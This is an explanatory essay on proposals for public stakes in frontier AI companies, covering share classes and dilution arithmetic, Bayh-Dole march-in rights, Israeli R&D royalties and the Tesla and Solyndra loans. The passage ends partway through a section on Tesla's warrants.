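# Public investment claims and the case for public stakes in frontier AI

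## What a public stake is and the grounds on which one is claimed

A public stake in a company is a claim that a government or public fund holds on the company's value or decisions, beyond ordinary taxation. It may be a block of shares, a percentage of sales, or a veto over a few named decisions. Governments have held such stakes in oil fields, railways and banks for generations. In 2026 US politicians took up the idea for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. President Donald Trump said in June that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in them, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax they would pay in their own stock. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies, and Anthropic was considering a "digital dividend", payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector, as The Financial Express reported.

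### Who owns the frontier developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The stock closed its first day on the Nasdaq at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the value at the same close at $1.3 trillion. The lower figure probably excludes Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares, without which the $1.75 trillion valuation falls to about $1.25 trillion. The higher figure is more useful here because non-voting shares carry the same claim on profits as other shares. Projections made before the listing put Amazon's holding at about 14.7 percent of the company and Google's at 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%,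 Google at 13.7%* (2026).

OpenAI is private, so its valuation comes from funding rounds. In early November it closed on $11 billion, the first part of a round that values it at $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion it had wanted (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). One of the investors was MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, so a public stake in a frontier developer already exists, though not an American one. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) lists the two largest holders as Microsoft, with 27 percent, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent. Those percentages date from a restructuring in October 2025, and sales of new shares since then have presumably reduced them.

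Elon Musk's xAI no longer has its own valuation because Musk made it part of SpaceX, his rocket company, early in 2026. SpaceX listed in June and was valued at $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and about $1.95 trillion by late November, according to ABC News. Investors in the listing could buy the Class A stock covered by SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while Musk keeps control through shares with more votes.

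Google is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's stock price reflects search, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI models, so investors can't use it to determine the value of Google's AI alone. The same is true of xAI within SpaceX. Alphabet said in June that it would increase its equity offerings to $84.75 billion, an unusually large sum for such a profitable company, The Financial Express reported. Google also owns a seventh of Anthropic, so Alphabet's shareholders indirectly own a small part of a competitor.

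### Money and votes

Ownership combines two kinds of rights that can be legally separated. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to dividends and the proceeds of a sale, while control rights entitle the holder to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions. Senator Sanders wants the public to have both, so that it can "stop what's bad and benefit from the financial gains of AI". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) similarly treat sharing the profits of AI and sharing its governance as separate aims that can conflict.

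Anthropic's own shares are a good illustration of how far the separation can go. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted. The terms are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

- Class A, the class on sale, carries a full claim on profits and one vote a share.
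- Class N carries the same claim on profits and, apart from what the law requires, no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners, Amazon and Google among them.
- Class F is a single share with no claim on profits. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a company that the seven co-founders control holds it.
- Class T has no claim on profits either. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, who use it to elect a majority of the board.
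- Class E gives other employees votes on a few limited matters, and no money.

OpenAI separates the two kinds of right in another way. Microsoft holds a slightly larger percentage of the company than the OpenAI Foundation does, but only the Foundation appoints the board. The size of a stake alone is therefore very little guide to the power that comes with it.

A government that wants a public stake can choose among several instruments, each with its own mix of money and control:

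| Form | Claim on money | Claim on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | Dividends and sale proceeds, in proportion to the holding | Votes, in proportion unless another class has extra ones |
| Non-voting share | The same as an ordinary share | None, or the legal minimum |
| Warrant | None until the holder buys the shares, at a price fixed in advance | None until then |
| Golden share | Little or none | Vetoes over named decisions |
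| Royalty | A percentage of sales or licence income | None |
| Tax paid in stock | Depends on the class of stock | Depends on the class of stock |

A warrant gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares at a set price. Suppose the US Treasury had held warrants to buy Anthropic shares at the listing price of $83. When the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, each warrant would have been worth at least $14.17. If the stock had instead fallen to $60, the Treasury would have let the warrants lapse and lost only what it gave for them. The OpenAI Foundation has similar rights to OpenAI shares, worth about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

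Golden shares are the opposite case, since they give a government veto rights with little ownership. The British government kept them in companies it privatised in the 1980s so that it could block a foreign takeover after selling nearly all its other shares. Anthropic's Class F and Class T stock are similar but privately held, and they carry far broader powers.

A company owes a royalty on its sales, even in years when it makes a loss. A company with sales of 100 and costs of 110 loses 10, or 13 if it also owes a 3 percent royalty. A shareholder in the same company would just receive no dividend that year. Royalties are easier to collect than a share of profits, because sales are harder to hide, but they add to the cost of every sale. Private investors also use royalties. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from its commercial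 arrangements with OpenAI came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including payments under a revenue-sharing agreement. That total also includes ordinary payments for computing, so the revenue share was smaller.

A tax paid in stock gives the government shares, and the rights it gets depend on which shares the law requires the company to hand over. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, one of the two law professors behind an earlier version of the idea, told The Financial Express that it would not give the government a controlling stake. The Sanders proposal, however, combines a 50 percent stake with seats on the board. Trump has talked about stakes that companies would give voluntarily, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* contrasts these with Sanders's compulsory one.

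### How many shares a percentage takes

A public fund can get shares from existing owners, or the company can issue new ones to it. New shares cause dilution: everyone else keeps the same number of shares and ends up with a smaller percentage. The arithmetic is simple but easy to get wrong. If a company has N shares and issues x new ones to the public, the public's fraction is x/(N + x). Set that equal to the target fraction s and solve for x:

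*x = sN / (1 − s)*

For a 5 percent stake, x is 0.05N/0.95, or about 0.0526N. For a 50 percent stake, x is 0.5N/0.5, or N, so the company must issue as many new shares as it already has. Issuing 0.5N shares would give the public only a third of the company.

Anthropic's first-day value and share price imply about 18 billion shares. A 5 percent public stake would therefore take some 950 million new ones, close to the 980 million that the company and its selling shareholders first offered in the listing. The difference lies in what comes back. Buyers in the listing paid $83 a share, and once the underwriters had taken up their extra allotment the total was about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). If the company instead issues shares for nothing, its total value stays where it was and more shares divide it. At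 the first day's price, a free 5 percent stake would move about $87 billion to the public and take each existing share from $97.17 to about $92.31. A free 50 percent stake would move about $875 billion and halve the price. (This assumes that investors do not also change their minds about the company, which with a 50 percent stake they surely would.)

Dilution also shrinks the public's stake once it has one. If the public holds 5 percent and the company sells new shares equal to a tenth of the existing total, the public's stake falls to about 4.5 percent. If the buyers paid full price, the public has not lost money, because it has a smaller share of a company with more cash. But it also has a smaller share of the votes, and companies that need this much capital will sell new shares repeatedly.

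In a company with several classes of shares, a holder's share of the votes can differ from its share of ownership. If Anthropic issued the new shares to the public as Class A stock and left its charter unchanged, the Class F share would still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote, regardless of how many other shares existed, and Class A holders would divide the remaining 49.9 percent. Given the projected holdings of Amazon and Google, a public stake of 5 percent would carry about 3.4 percent of the general vote, and a stake of 50 percent would carry about 29 percent. Neither would give the public any say in electing the majority of the board, which the trust chooses. Even a right to half of Anthropic's profits would therefore not give the public control unless a law or a deal also changed the company's governance rules.

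### Why a profits tax is already something like a share

The US government has a claim on the profits of each of these companies through the corporate income tax. Under certain conditions, such a tax is equivalent to a non-voting share. Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave, in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944), showed that a government that lets investors offset their losses in full shares in their risks as well as their gains. E. Cary Brown, in a 1948 essay on business taxes and the incentive to invest, analyzed the case where a company can deduct the whole cost of an investment at once.

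Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 150, and the tax rate is 20 percent. The company deducts the 100 immediately, which cuts its tax bill by 20, or brings a refund of 20 if it has no other profit to tax, so it spends only 80 of its own money. When the 150 arrives, it pays 30 in tax and keeps 120. The government has put in 20 and received 30, while the company has put in 80 and kept 120, so both have made 50 percent, the same return the project would have earned with no tax. If the project returns only 50, the government gets back 10 of its 20 and the company 40 of its 80, so both lose half. The government is in the same position as a silent partner who paid for a fifth of the project.

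If the project returns only what investors could have earned elsewhere at the same risk, the government has paid in 20 for a return worth 20, and the tax has raised nothing in present value. The tax raises revenue in present value only from projects that do better than that, so it falls on exceptional profits and leaves the ordinary return on capital effectively untaxed.

The actual American tax, at 21 percent, is close to the ideal in some ways and far from it in others. Since 2025, companies can again deduct the full cost of most equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it, and they can immediately deduct the cost of research they do in the United States. They must spread the deduction for a data-centre building over 39 years. A company that borrows to buy chips can deduct both the chips and, within limits, the interest, which is more generous than the partnership model.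 Multinationals can also book some of their profits in countries with lower rates.

The tax differs most from a partnership in its treatment of losses, which the Treasury does not refund. A company without profits must carry its losses forward, without interest, and may use them to offset at most 80 percent of its income in any later year. If the company behind the earlier project, which cost 100 and returned 50, has no other income, it may deduct only 40 of its old losses when the 50 arrives. At the 20 percent rate, it owes 2 in tax on the remaining 10. A true 20 percent partner would have put in 20 and taken out 10, whereas the Treasury puts in nothing and collects 2. The partnership model fits fairly well for an established giant like Alphabet, which has plenty of profit to deduct losses from, but much worse for young developers with years of losses.

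Unlike the corporate tax, a public stake would give the public a claim on value that exists now, and this is the main thing it would add. Investors price Anthropic and OpenAI on profits they expect years from now. The tax will collect nothing on those profits until the companies report them, at whatever rate Congress then sets, but a shareholder can sell tomorrow. Shares also carry a claim on profits wherever in the world the company books them, and they can come with votes.

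But a stake that the government gets for free differs from the one in Brown's example, where the partner pays a fifth of the cost. Existing owners would have paid the whole cost and would give up part of the return. The stake would also add to the government's existing claim through taxes. A government that taxes profits at 21 percent and owns 5 percent of what is left has a claim on about 25 percent of the total. If it owned half of the shares, its claim would be about 60 percent.

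### Six grounds for a claim

This arithmetic does not bear on whether the public has a right to a stake. People who think the public has that right have offered six main reasons, three of which rest on something the public contributed.

One ground for claiming a public stake is public research funding. Government agencies in the United States and Canada paid for work on neural networks through decades when few companies wanted to. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued generally that taxpayers who carry the early risk of a technology should share in its rewards, as any other early investor would.

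**Subsidised computing.** AI models need large data centres, and governments help to pay for them through tax exemptions, cheap loans, grants to chip factories and publicly funded power lines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants with the government but did not pursue them for data centres. The argument for a public stake is that whoever supplies capital or absorbs losses should get the terms a private financier would demand.

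**Public data.** Developers trained their models on text, images and code that the public produced, mostly without paying for it. Seger and colleagues described sharing AI profits as partly compensation for the labour and creativity behind that material, which they traced back through "centuries of human effort". Some advocates compare the data to Alaska's oil, a common resource whose revenues fund a yearly dividend for each resident.

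The other three reasons would hold, if they hold at all, even if the public had contributed nothing.

**Exceptional profits.** If a few companies come to earn far more than was needed to attract their investors, the public can take part of the surplus without discouraging the investment that produced it. Brown's tax follows the same logic. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, developers would promise to donate a meaningful portion of their profits once those profits passed a very high threshold. Seger and colleagues gave the example of a threshold of 1 percent of the world's economic output, which is now more than a trillion dollars a year.

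One argument for a public stake is that it would insure people against job loss. Most households live on wages and own few shares. If AI replaces a lot of human labour, wages may fall while the owners of AI grow rich. A public fund with shares in the developers would gain most in that case, and could pay the money out to the people who had lost income. The fund would be worth less if the disruption never came, but the public would also have less need for it.

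**A voice for those exposed to the risk.** People who never buy an AI product may still be harmed by an accident, a cyberattack or a weapon that AI helped someone build. They are neither customers nor shareholders, so they have no influence inside the company. Those who argue on this ground want control rights that give the public a say in what developers build and release, and a dividend of any size would not meet that demand.

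## The Bayh-Dole Act and publicly funded research

The US government pays for a great deal of research that it does not carry out itself. In fiscal 2023 it committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research, including about $42 billion for universities and colleges, according to *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Since 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act has determined who owns the inventions from this research. Anyone who argues that research funding entitles the public to a share of AI profits has to account for the Act, which gives the Treasury almost no money, although Congress considered a version that would have given it some.

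### Who owns a federally funded invention

Before the Act, the agency that paid for research normally owned any patent on the results, even if it had covered only a small part of the cost. A university or company that wanted the rights had to go through a long waiver procedure. The rules varied by agency, and the Senate Judiciary Committee counted at least 24 sets of them in its 1979 report on the bill, *University and Small Business Patent Procedures Act*. Agencies mostly offered non-exclusive licences, which competitors could also get, so companies had little reason to pay to turn an invention into a product. The government held more than 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 4 percent of them, while universities had licensed a third of theirs.

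Supporters of the bill relied heavily on that comparison, but it was unfair. The law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996 that many of the government's patents came from defence contractors who could have kept the rights but hadn't wanted them.

The Act reversed the default for universities, other nonprofits and small companies. Under GPO's *Title 35—Patents* (2012), a university that makes an invention with federal money must disclose it to the funding agency and then has two years to decide whether to keep the title. If it keeps the title, it must apply for a patent before the usual legal deadline, and the patent must state that the government supported the work and has certain rights in the invention. If the university misses one of these steps, the government may take the title.

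The government also gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to use the invention, or to have someone use it on the government's behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act*, however, GAO concluded in 2003 that the licence does not entitle agencies to a discount on commercial products that contain a federally funded invention.

The Act requires a university to share its royalties with the inventor, without setting a percentage, and to spend what remains after expenses on research or education. A small company may keep the money. The Act does not cover large companies, but in 1983 President Ronald Reagan told agencies to give them the same terms wherever the law allowed.

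In this system, the Treasury has a direct claim on licence income only from federally owned laboratories run by universities and other contractors. Such a laboratory keeps its net licence income up to 5 percent of its annual budget and pays the Treasury 15 percent of anything above that. A laboratory with a budget of $1 billion would owe nothing unless its net licence income exceeded $50 million. The rate was once 75 percent, according to 2007 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress lowered it in 2011.

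### March-in rights

The government's strongest power under the Act is its march-in rights. The agency that funded an invention can require the patent's owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. It can do this in four situations:

- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not likely to do so within a reasonable time.
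- There is a health or safety need that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting.
- Federal regulations require some public use of the invention, and the owner and licensees are not reasonably providing it.
- An exclusive licensee has broken the required promise to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise.

No agency has ever exercised its march-in rights under the Act. GAO found that outside parties have filed about a dozen petitions since 1980, most of them about the price of drugs and other medical products, and that agencies have declined every one. The petitioners relied mainly on the Act's definition of practical use, which requires that an invention's benefits be available to the public "on reasonable terms". They took this to include a reasonable price.

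The best-known case concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost uninsured patients up to $178,000 a year. University of California researchers had made the underlying inventions with grants from the health and defence departments, both of which refused to march in. In its 2023 decision the health department said that the drug was already widely available and that a march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, because the proceedings would take too long relative to the patents' remaining life. The Act itself causes much of that delay, since an agency's decision has no effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals, as UNeMed's *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh Dole Act* (2026) notes. Agencies have also refused to march in over shortages. In 2010 the maker of Fabrazyme, a rare-disease drug, could not produce enough of it, but the National Institutes of Health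 (NIH) refused to march in because a second manufacturer would have needed years to win approval.

In December 2023 the Biden administration published draft guidance under which agencies could treat a high price as one reason to march in. About 91 percent of the 51,762 public comments supported it, and every university that commented opposed it. Two years later the agency responsible still had no date for finishing the guidance. Several people told GAO that march-in rights are useful as a threat even though no agency has ever used them. They may be right, but after 46 years of refusals companies seem to have little reason to worry.

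These rights would also be poorly suited to controlling a dangerous technology. Even under the health or safety clause, an agency can only let more companies make the product. A regulator who feared an AI model would usually want to restrict who could make it.

### The payback clause that Congress dropped

The Senate's version of the bill included recoupment, a rule that those who profit from a public grant must pay some of it back. A university or small company that earned more than $70,000 in a year from licensing an invention would have owed the government 15 percent of the excess. The clause largely exempted non-exclusive licences, to encourage universities to grant them. An organisation that sold products of its own would have owed a negotiated rate of up to 5 percent on sales above $1 million a year, until it had repaid the federal money that funded the invention.

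A university that earned $10 million in a year from an exclusive licence would have owed 15 percent of $9.93 million, or about $1.49 million, and the same amount each year that the income continued. A small company with $100 million in sales and a $2 million grant might have owed as much as $4.95 million under the percentage alone, but the ceiling would have limited its payment to $2 million. Companies would therefore have repaid no more than their grants, while universities would have paid a share of their licence income without a ceiling. Another draft, *Sec. 204, Return of Government Investment*, applied the ceiling to both and set much higher thresholds of $2.5 million in licence income or $20 million in sales over ten years.

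The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that most witnesses, including small-business owners, accepted the principle and complained only about the details. The committee added that it did not mean to turn research funding into "a strictly business proposition". Both sponsors defended the clause on the Senate floor in April 1980. Bayh said it would let the taxpayer get back the cost of the research and have the product too.

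The Senate passed the bill with the recoupment clause, but the law enacted that December omitted it. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress came to see recoupment as hard to administer and an added burden on anyone working with the government, and settled for the taxes, jobs and growth that new products would bring. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), an advocacy group that defends the Act, says the funding agencies asked Congress to remove the clause because it would deter licensing.

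There is some indirect evidence for that fear. In 1989 NIH began to require "reasonable pricing" of drugs from its research agreements with companies. The agreements collapsed and NIH dropped the condition in 1995, according to *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act*, which opposes price controls. A vague condition on prices probably frightens a drug company more than a fixed percentage of licence income does, so I would not infer much from this about a 15 percent royalty.

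Google's search engine gives an idea of what the clause might have brought in. Larry Page developed PageRank, the method behind it, at Stanford with support from a National Science Foundation grant. Stanford owned the patent and licensed it to Google for 1.8 million shares, which the university had sold by 2005 for about $336 million. The government received nothing from the licence, but 15 percent of the sale proceeds would have been roughly $50 million, if it had counted the shares as licence income.

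### Lutnick's demand and the Harvard patents

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick revived the idea of a government share in 2025, on much harsher terms. In an interview for Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025), he proposed that the government take a cut of the revenue from university patents made possible by federal funding. Zhang (2025) reported in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* that Lutnick wanted half, and that he said it would pay for Social Security and end the country's $2 trillion deficits.

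The sums are much smaller than that. Harvard took in $54 million from commercialising all its research in fiscal 2024, according to Axios' *Lutnick wants U.S. to profit from university patents* (2025). One expert thought the plan could cost universities $1.8 billion (Ritti, 2025, *Patent proposal by Lutnick could cost universities $1.8 billion, expert warns*), which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the deficit Lutnick mentioned. Universities must also spend their net royalties on research or education, so the government would partly be taking money from work it otherwise pays for.

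Little seems to have come of the demand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Lutnick's department, issued a funding notice under which it may require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue. But Zhang noted that the deals the administration had struck with Columbia and Brown by October 2025 did not mention patents.

On August 8, 2025, a month before the interview, Lutnick wrote to Harvard that the government planned to march in on its patents, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). He accused the university of failing to disclose inventions on time, to favour American industry and to put its inventions to practical use. He threatened to license Harvard's patents to others and to take title to any invention it had not properly disclosed, as MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains. However, only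 the agency that funded an invention can begin a march-in, and none appeared to have done so when the law firm Quarles wrote *March-In Rights Revisited*.

No known licence or transfer of a Harvard patent has followed, and GAO reported in February 2026 that agencies had never used march-in rights. Moody (2026) reports in *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* that the wider dispute, over billions of dollars in research funding and Harvard's right to enrol foreign students, was before a federal appeals court in October. Agencies had refused for decades to use march-in rights over drug prices, but a cabinet secretary then sought to use them during a political fight with a university. A government with control rights in an AI company could also try to use them in a political fight.

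Others have since proposed gentler versions. In *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Thomas Woodson suggested a profit share in three stages. A start-up would pay nothing until it had covered its early costs, then perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its net profits until it had returned some multiple of the public investment. Companies with blockbuster products, say those with over $500 million in annual revenue, would pay about 20 percent of profits until the patents expired. Joseph Allen, who worked on the original bill as an aide to Bayh, rejects the whole approach. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (2026), he calls running federal research like a government venture fund "a profoundly bad idea".

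In *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), the economist Dean Baker objected that a government that takes a share of drug profits leaves high prices in place. He would have the government pay for development and testing as well as research, and let any manufacturer sell the resulting drug as a cheap generic. A government that applied this approach to AI would build models itself and let anyone use them.

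### Israel's royalties

Israel has collected royalties on state-funded research and development for decades. The Israel Innovation Authority, formerly the Office of the Chief Scientist, gives companies grants that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of an approved project's costs. The company owes nothing unless the project leads to a product, in which case it pays a royalty on sales, usually 3 to 5 percent, until it has repaid the grant with interest.

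A company with a $1 million grant and annual sales of $5 million would pay $150,000 a year at a 3 percent royalty, and would need nearly seven years to repay the grant, before interest. The arrangement is therefore closer to a loan that the state forgives if the company fails than to a share in the company. Successful companies repay at most the grant plus interest, so their royalties cannot make up for the grants lost to failures.

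The rules on moving work abroad are much tougher. A company that shifts manufacturing out of Israel needs permission and may have to repay up to three times the grant. To transfer the know-how to a foreign owner, it also needs permission and must pay a fee based on the state's share of the project's costs. Suppose the state contributed $2 million of a $10 million project, and a foreign buyer pays $200 million for the technology. The state's proportional share would be $40 million, but the law caps the fee at six times the grants, which here is $12 million plus interest. The cap drops to three times the grants if the company keeps most of its research staff in Israel for several years. These restrictions continue even after the company has paid all its royalties.

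The grants seem to have increased research, at least in small companies. In *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (2002), Saul Lach compared Israeli manufacturers that received grants with those that didn't. In small firms, an extra shekel of subsidy led the company to spend about 11 more shekels of its own on R&D. But large firms received most of the money, and the average effect across all firms was only 0.23 shekels, too small to distinguish from zero. The grants Lach studied came with royalty obligations, so we can't tell from these figures what the royalties alone did, but the results suggest that a modest repayment duty doesn't ruin a grant programme. According to figures compiled by the economist Manuel Trajtenberg, annual royalties were roughly a third of what the office paid out each year by the end of the 1990s.

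The limits on know-how are probably the larger deterrent. Israeli companies listed in New York routinely warn investors that the rules could complicate a sale to a foreign buyer, and Israel has loosened the rules several times since 2005.

The Israeli system also has an advantage over Bayh-Dole for software, because a company owes the royalty on sales of whatever the project produced, patented or not. But this works only because the state funds a particular company to develop a particular product. The state could not use it to charge a company that read about an idea in a journal.

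### The public money behind AI

Much of modern AI began with public grants. In the 1950s, the US Navy's research office funded the perceptron, an early neural network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams thanked the same office, along with a private foundation, in their 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money, and Canadian agencies supported his work through the long period when neural networks were out of fashion. From 2004 he led a research programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that receives government funding.

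Today's language models rely on research that Canada helped fund. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the words in a sentence by their relevance to the next word it produces. They acknowledged support from NSERC (Canada's science council), CIFAR and publicly funded computing centres. Three years later, Google researchers based the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, entirely on attention.

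Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar history. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of it at the University of Massachusetts with US Air Force funding. Sutton later moved to the University of Alberta, where the provincial government supported the research.

The record is more mixed for the image datasets. MNIST, the handwritten digits on which a generation of researchers tested their systems, came from samples that the National Institute of Standards and Technology gathered. CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs from Toronto, is named after the Canadian institute that supported it. ImageNet, the much larger collection that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that several US agencies funded. But Quartz reported in 2017 that Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet,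 won none of the federal grants she applied for at the beginning.

Researchers have also tried to measure this kind of dependence across the whole economy. *Government-Funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation* (Fleming et al., 2019) counted a US patent as relying on federal research if the government owned or funded either the patent itself or a patent or paper it cited. By that standard, nearly a third of recent patents qualified. *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (Azoulay et al., 2025) separated indirect links from direct ones, the only kind the Bayh-Dole Act covers, for drugs approved since 2000. About three in five had patents that cited NIH-funded papers, but fewer than one in ten had a patent that acknowledged NIH funding.

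### Why the Act has little hold on AI developers

The government has rights only in a "subject invention", which must be something patentable that the recipient of a federal grant or contract conceived, or first made to work, with that money. Most of the results that matter for AI don't meet this definition. Researchers published backpropagation, reinforcement learning algorithms and the attention mechanism in papers that anyone could use, and after a year or so no one could have patented them. Any patent would also have been temporary, since US patents normally expire 20 years after filing, and those filed before December 2006 have now expired.

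American law also gives the US government no rights in inventions that the Canadian government funded. Google, for example, holds a US patent on dropout, a training technique that Hinton and his students developed in Toronto with Canadian grants. Canadian taxpayers have no rights in the patent either, because NSERC claims no ownership of the inventions it funds.

Over the past decade, AI research has moved into companies. Google patented the transformer, which its own staff invented. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. A frontier developer's advantage over its competitors is mostly computing power, staff, data, and trained models whose details it keeps secret. A march-in order would not reach any of these. Even if Congress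 restored the 1980 payback clause and could apply it retroactively, the government would collect very little from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Risk and reward

The legal position doesn't settle whether the public has a moral claim to a share of the rewards. Mazzucato's case for such a share, in *The Entrepreneurial State*, rests on a comparison with venture capital. A venture capitalist expects most investments to fail and makes up the losses with large stakes in the few that succeed. The state also has failures but holds no stake in its successes, among which Mazzucato counted Google's search algorithm and the federal loan to Tesla. She proposed that governments take shares, keep part of the patent rights or make loans whose repayment depends on income, and put the proceeds into a fund for future research.

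The argument works best where the state acted as an investor, choosing a company and risking money on it. An agency that funded neural network research in 1985 expected no financial return, and it got what it had paid for when the papers came out. The grant was meant to produce publications because an idea is worth more to the public when anyone can use it for free. Sampat (2003) found that in most industries universities contribute more by putting knowledge in the public domain than by patenting and licensing it. If AI companies had needed a licence for backpropagation, there would probably have been fewer of them and less competition.

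Still, being free to use an idea doesn't entitle a company to keep everything it earns from it. Defenders of Bayh-Dole answer that companies already pay for public research through taxes, which give the government a share of their profits in any case. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wrote that the government collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks as it would from half of all university royalties, Zhang reported. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since many companies in those parks would have existed and paid taxes somewhere else. A better argument is that the benefits of basic research spread too widely to trace. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), credited government-funded research with roughly a quarter of US business productivity growth since the Second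 World War. If the benefits are that widespread, a general tax is a sensible way for the government to recover a share of them. Mazzucato replies that large technology companies are very good at avoiding tax, which is a strong reason to make the tax harder to avoid.

The hardest problem for a claim to shares is deciding who would get them. Researchers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Japan did the early work on neural networks and reinforcement learning, some at universities and some at company laboratories such as Bell Labs. Suppose, for illustration, that all the public grants behind AI came to $20 billion and that companies have since spent $1 trillion. The proportional method that Israel uses for know-how would give the public funders about 2 percent in total, which the United States would have to share with Canada and the other countries. A venture capitalist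 would want far more for having invested first, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much more. A large stake for the American public alone therefore needs some other justification.

Many of these difficulties arise because the claim comes after the money has been spent. A funder can instead put its terms in the contract, as New York City did in October 2026, when it gave New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory. *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* (Custer, 2026) reported that the city will have representatives on the laboratory's executive board and a share of the revenue from new technologies that emerge there. In November the city agreed to put $15.8 million into two Vanderbilt University laboratories in return for a share of revenue from the inventions they make over ten years. The federal government could attach similar terms to its AI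 grants, and a university would probably accept them. But frontier developers raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors and could turn the grants down.

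## The Tesla and Solyndra loans and public support for AI computing

A government that lends to a company can write a claim on the company's future value into the loan contract. The US Department of Energy did this in January 2010, when it agreed to lend $465 million to Tesla, then a small maker of electric sports cars, and took warrants on its stock. Four months earlier it had guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made solar panels. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Tesla repaid its loan in 2013, which cancelled the warrants, and later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The public took the loss on Solyndra and got only its money back, with interest, from Tesla. Mazzucato and others cite the two loans as evidence that governments should share in the gains when companies they support succeed.

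### The loss on Solyndra

A loan guarantee usually protects a private lender, but Solyndra's lender was the Treasury's own Federal Financing Bank, as the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012) explains. The government therefore both supplied the money and promised to cover the loss. Solyndra used the loan to build a factory in Fremont, California, and had drawn more than $500 million by the time the company closed. From 2009 to 2011, its panels cost $3.92 a watt more to make than they sold for, according to a bankruptcy report that the Center for Public Integrity described.

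*The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2015), the report of a four-year investigation, found that Solyndra had given the department misleading information and that the department had missed several chances to notice. In early 2011, when Solyndra was running out of cash, the department agreed that private investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid before taxpayers if the company went bankrupt. A lender with half a billion dollars at risk has a strong reason to keep a failing company going, and a government shareholder would have the same reason.

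Warrants on Solyndra's stock would have been worthless after the bankruptcy. Warrants can offset losses like this one only if the government also holds them in companies that succeed, and keeps them until those companies succeed.

### What Tesla's warrants would have been worth

The terms are in Tesla's annual report for 2010. The department could buy up to 9,255,035 preferred shares at $2.51 each. When Tesla listed on the stock market in July 2010, this became a right to buy up to 3,090,111 ordinary shares at $7.54 each. The right would take effect only from December 2018, in quarterly portions through December 2022, and the size of each portion depended on how much of the loan Tesla still owed. The department then had until December 15, 2023 to buy the shares.

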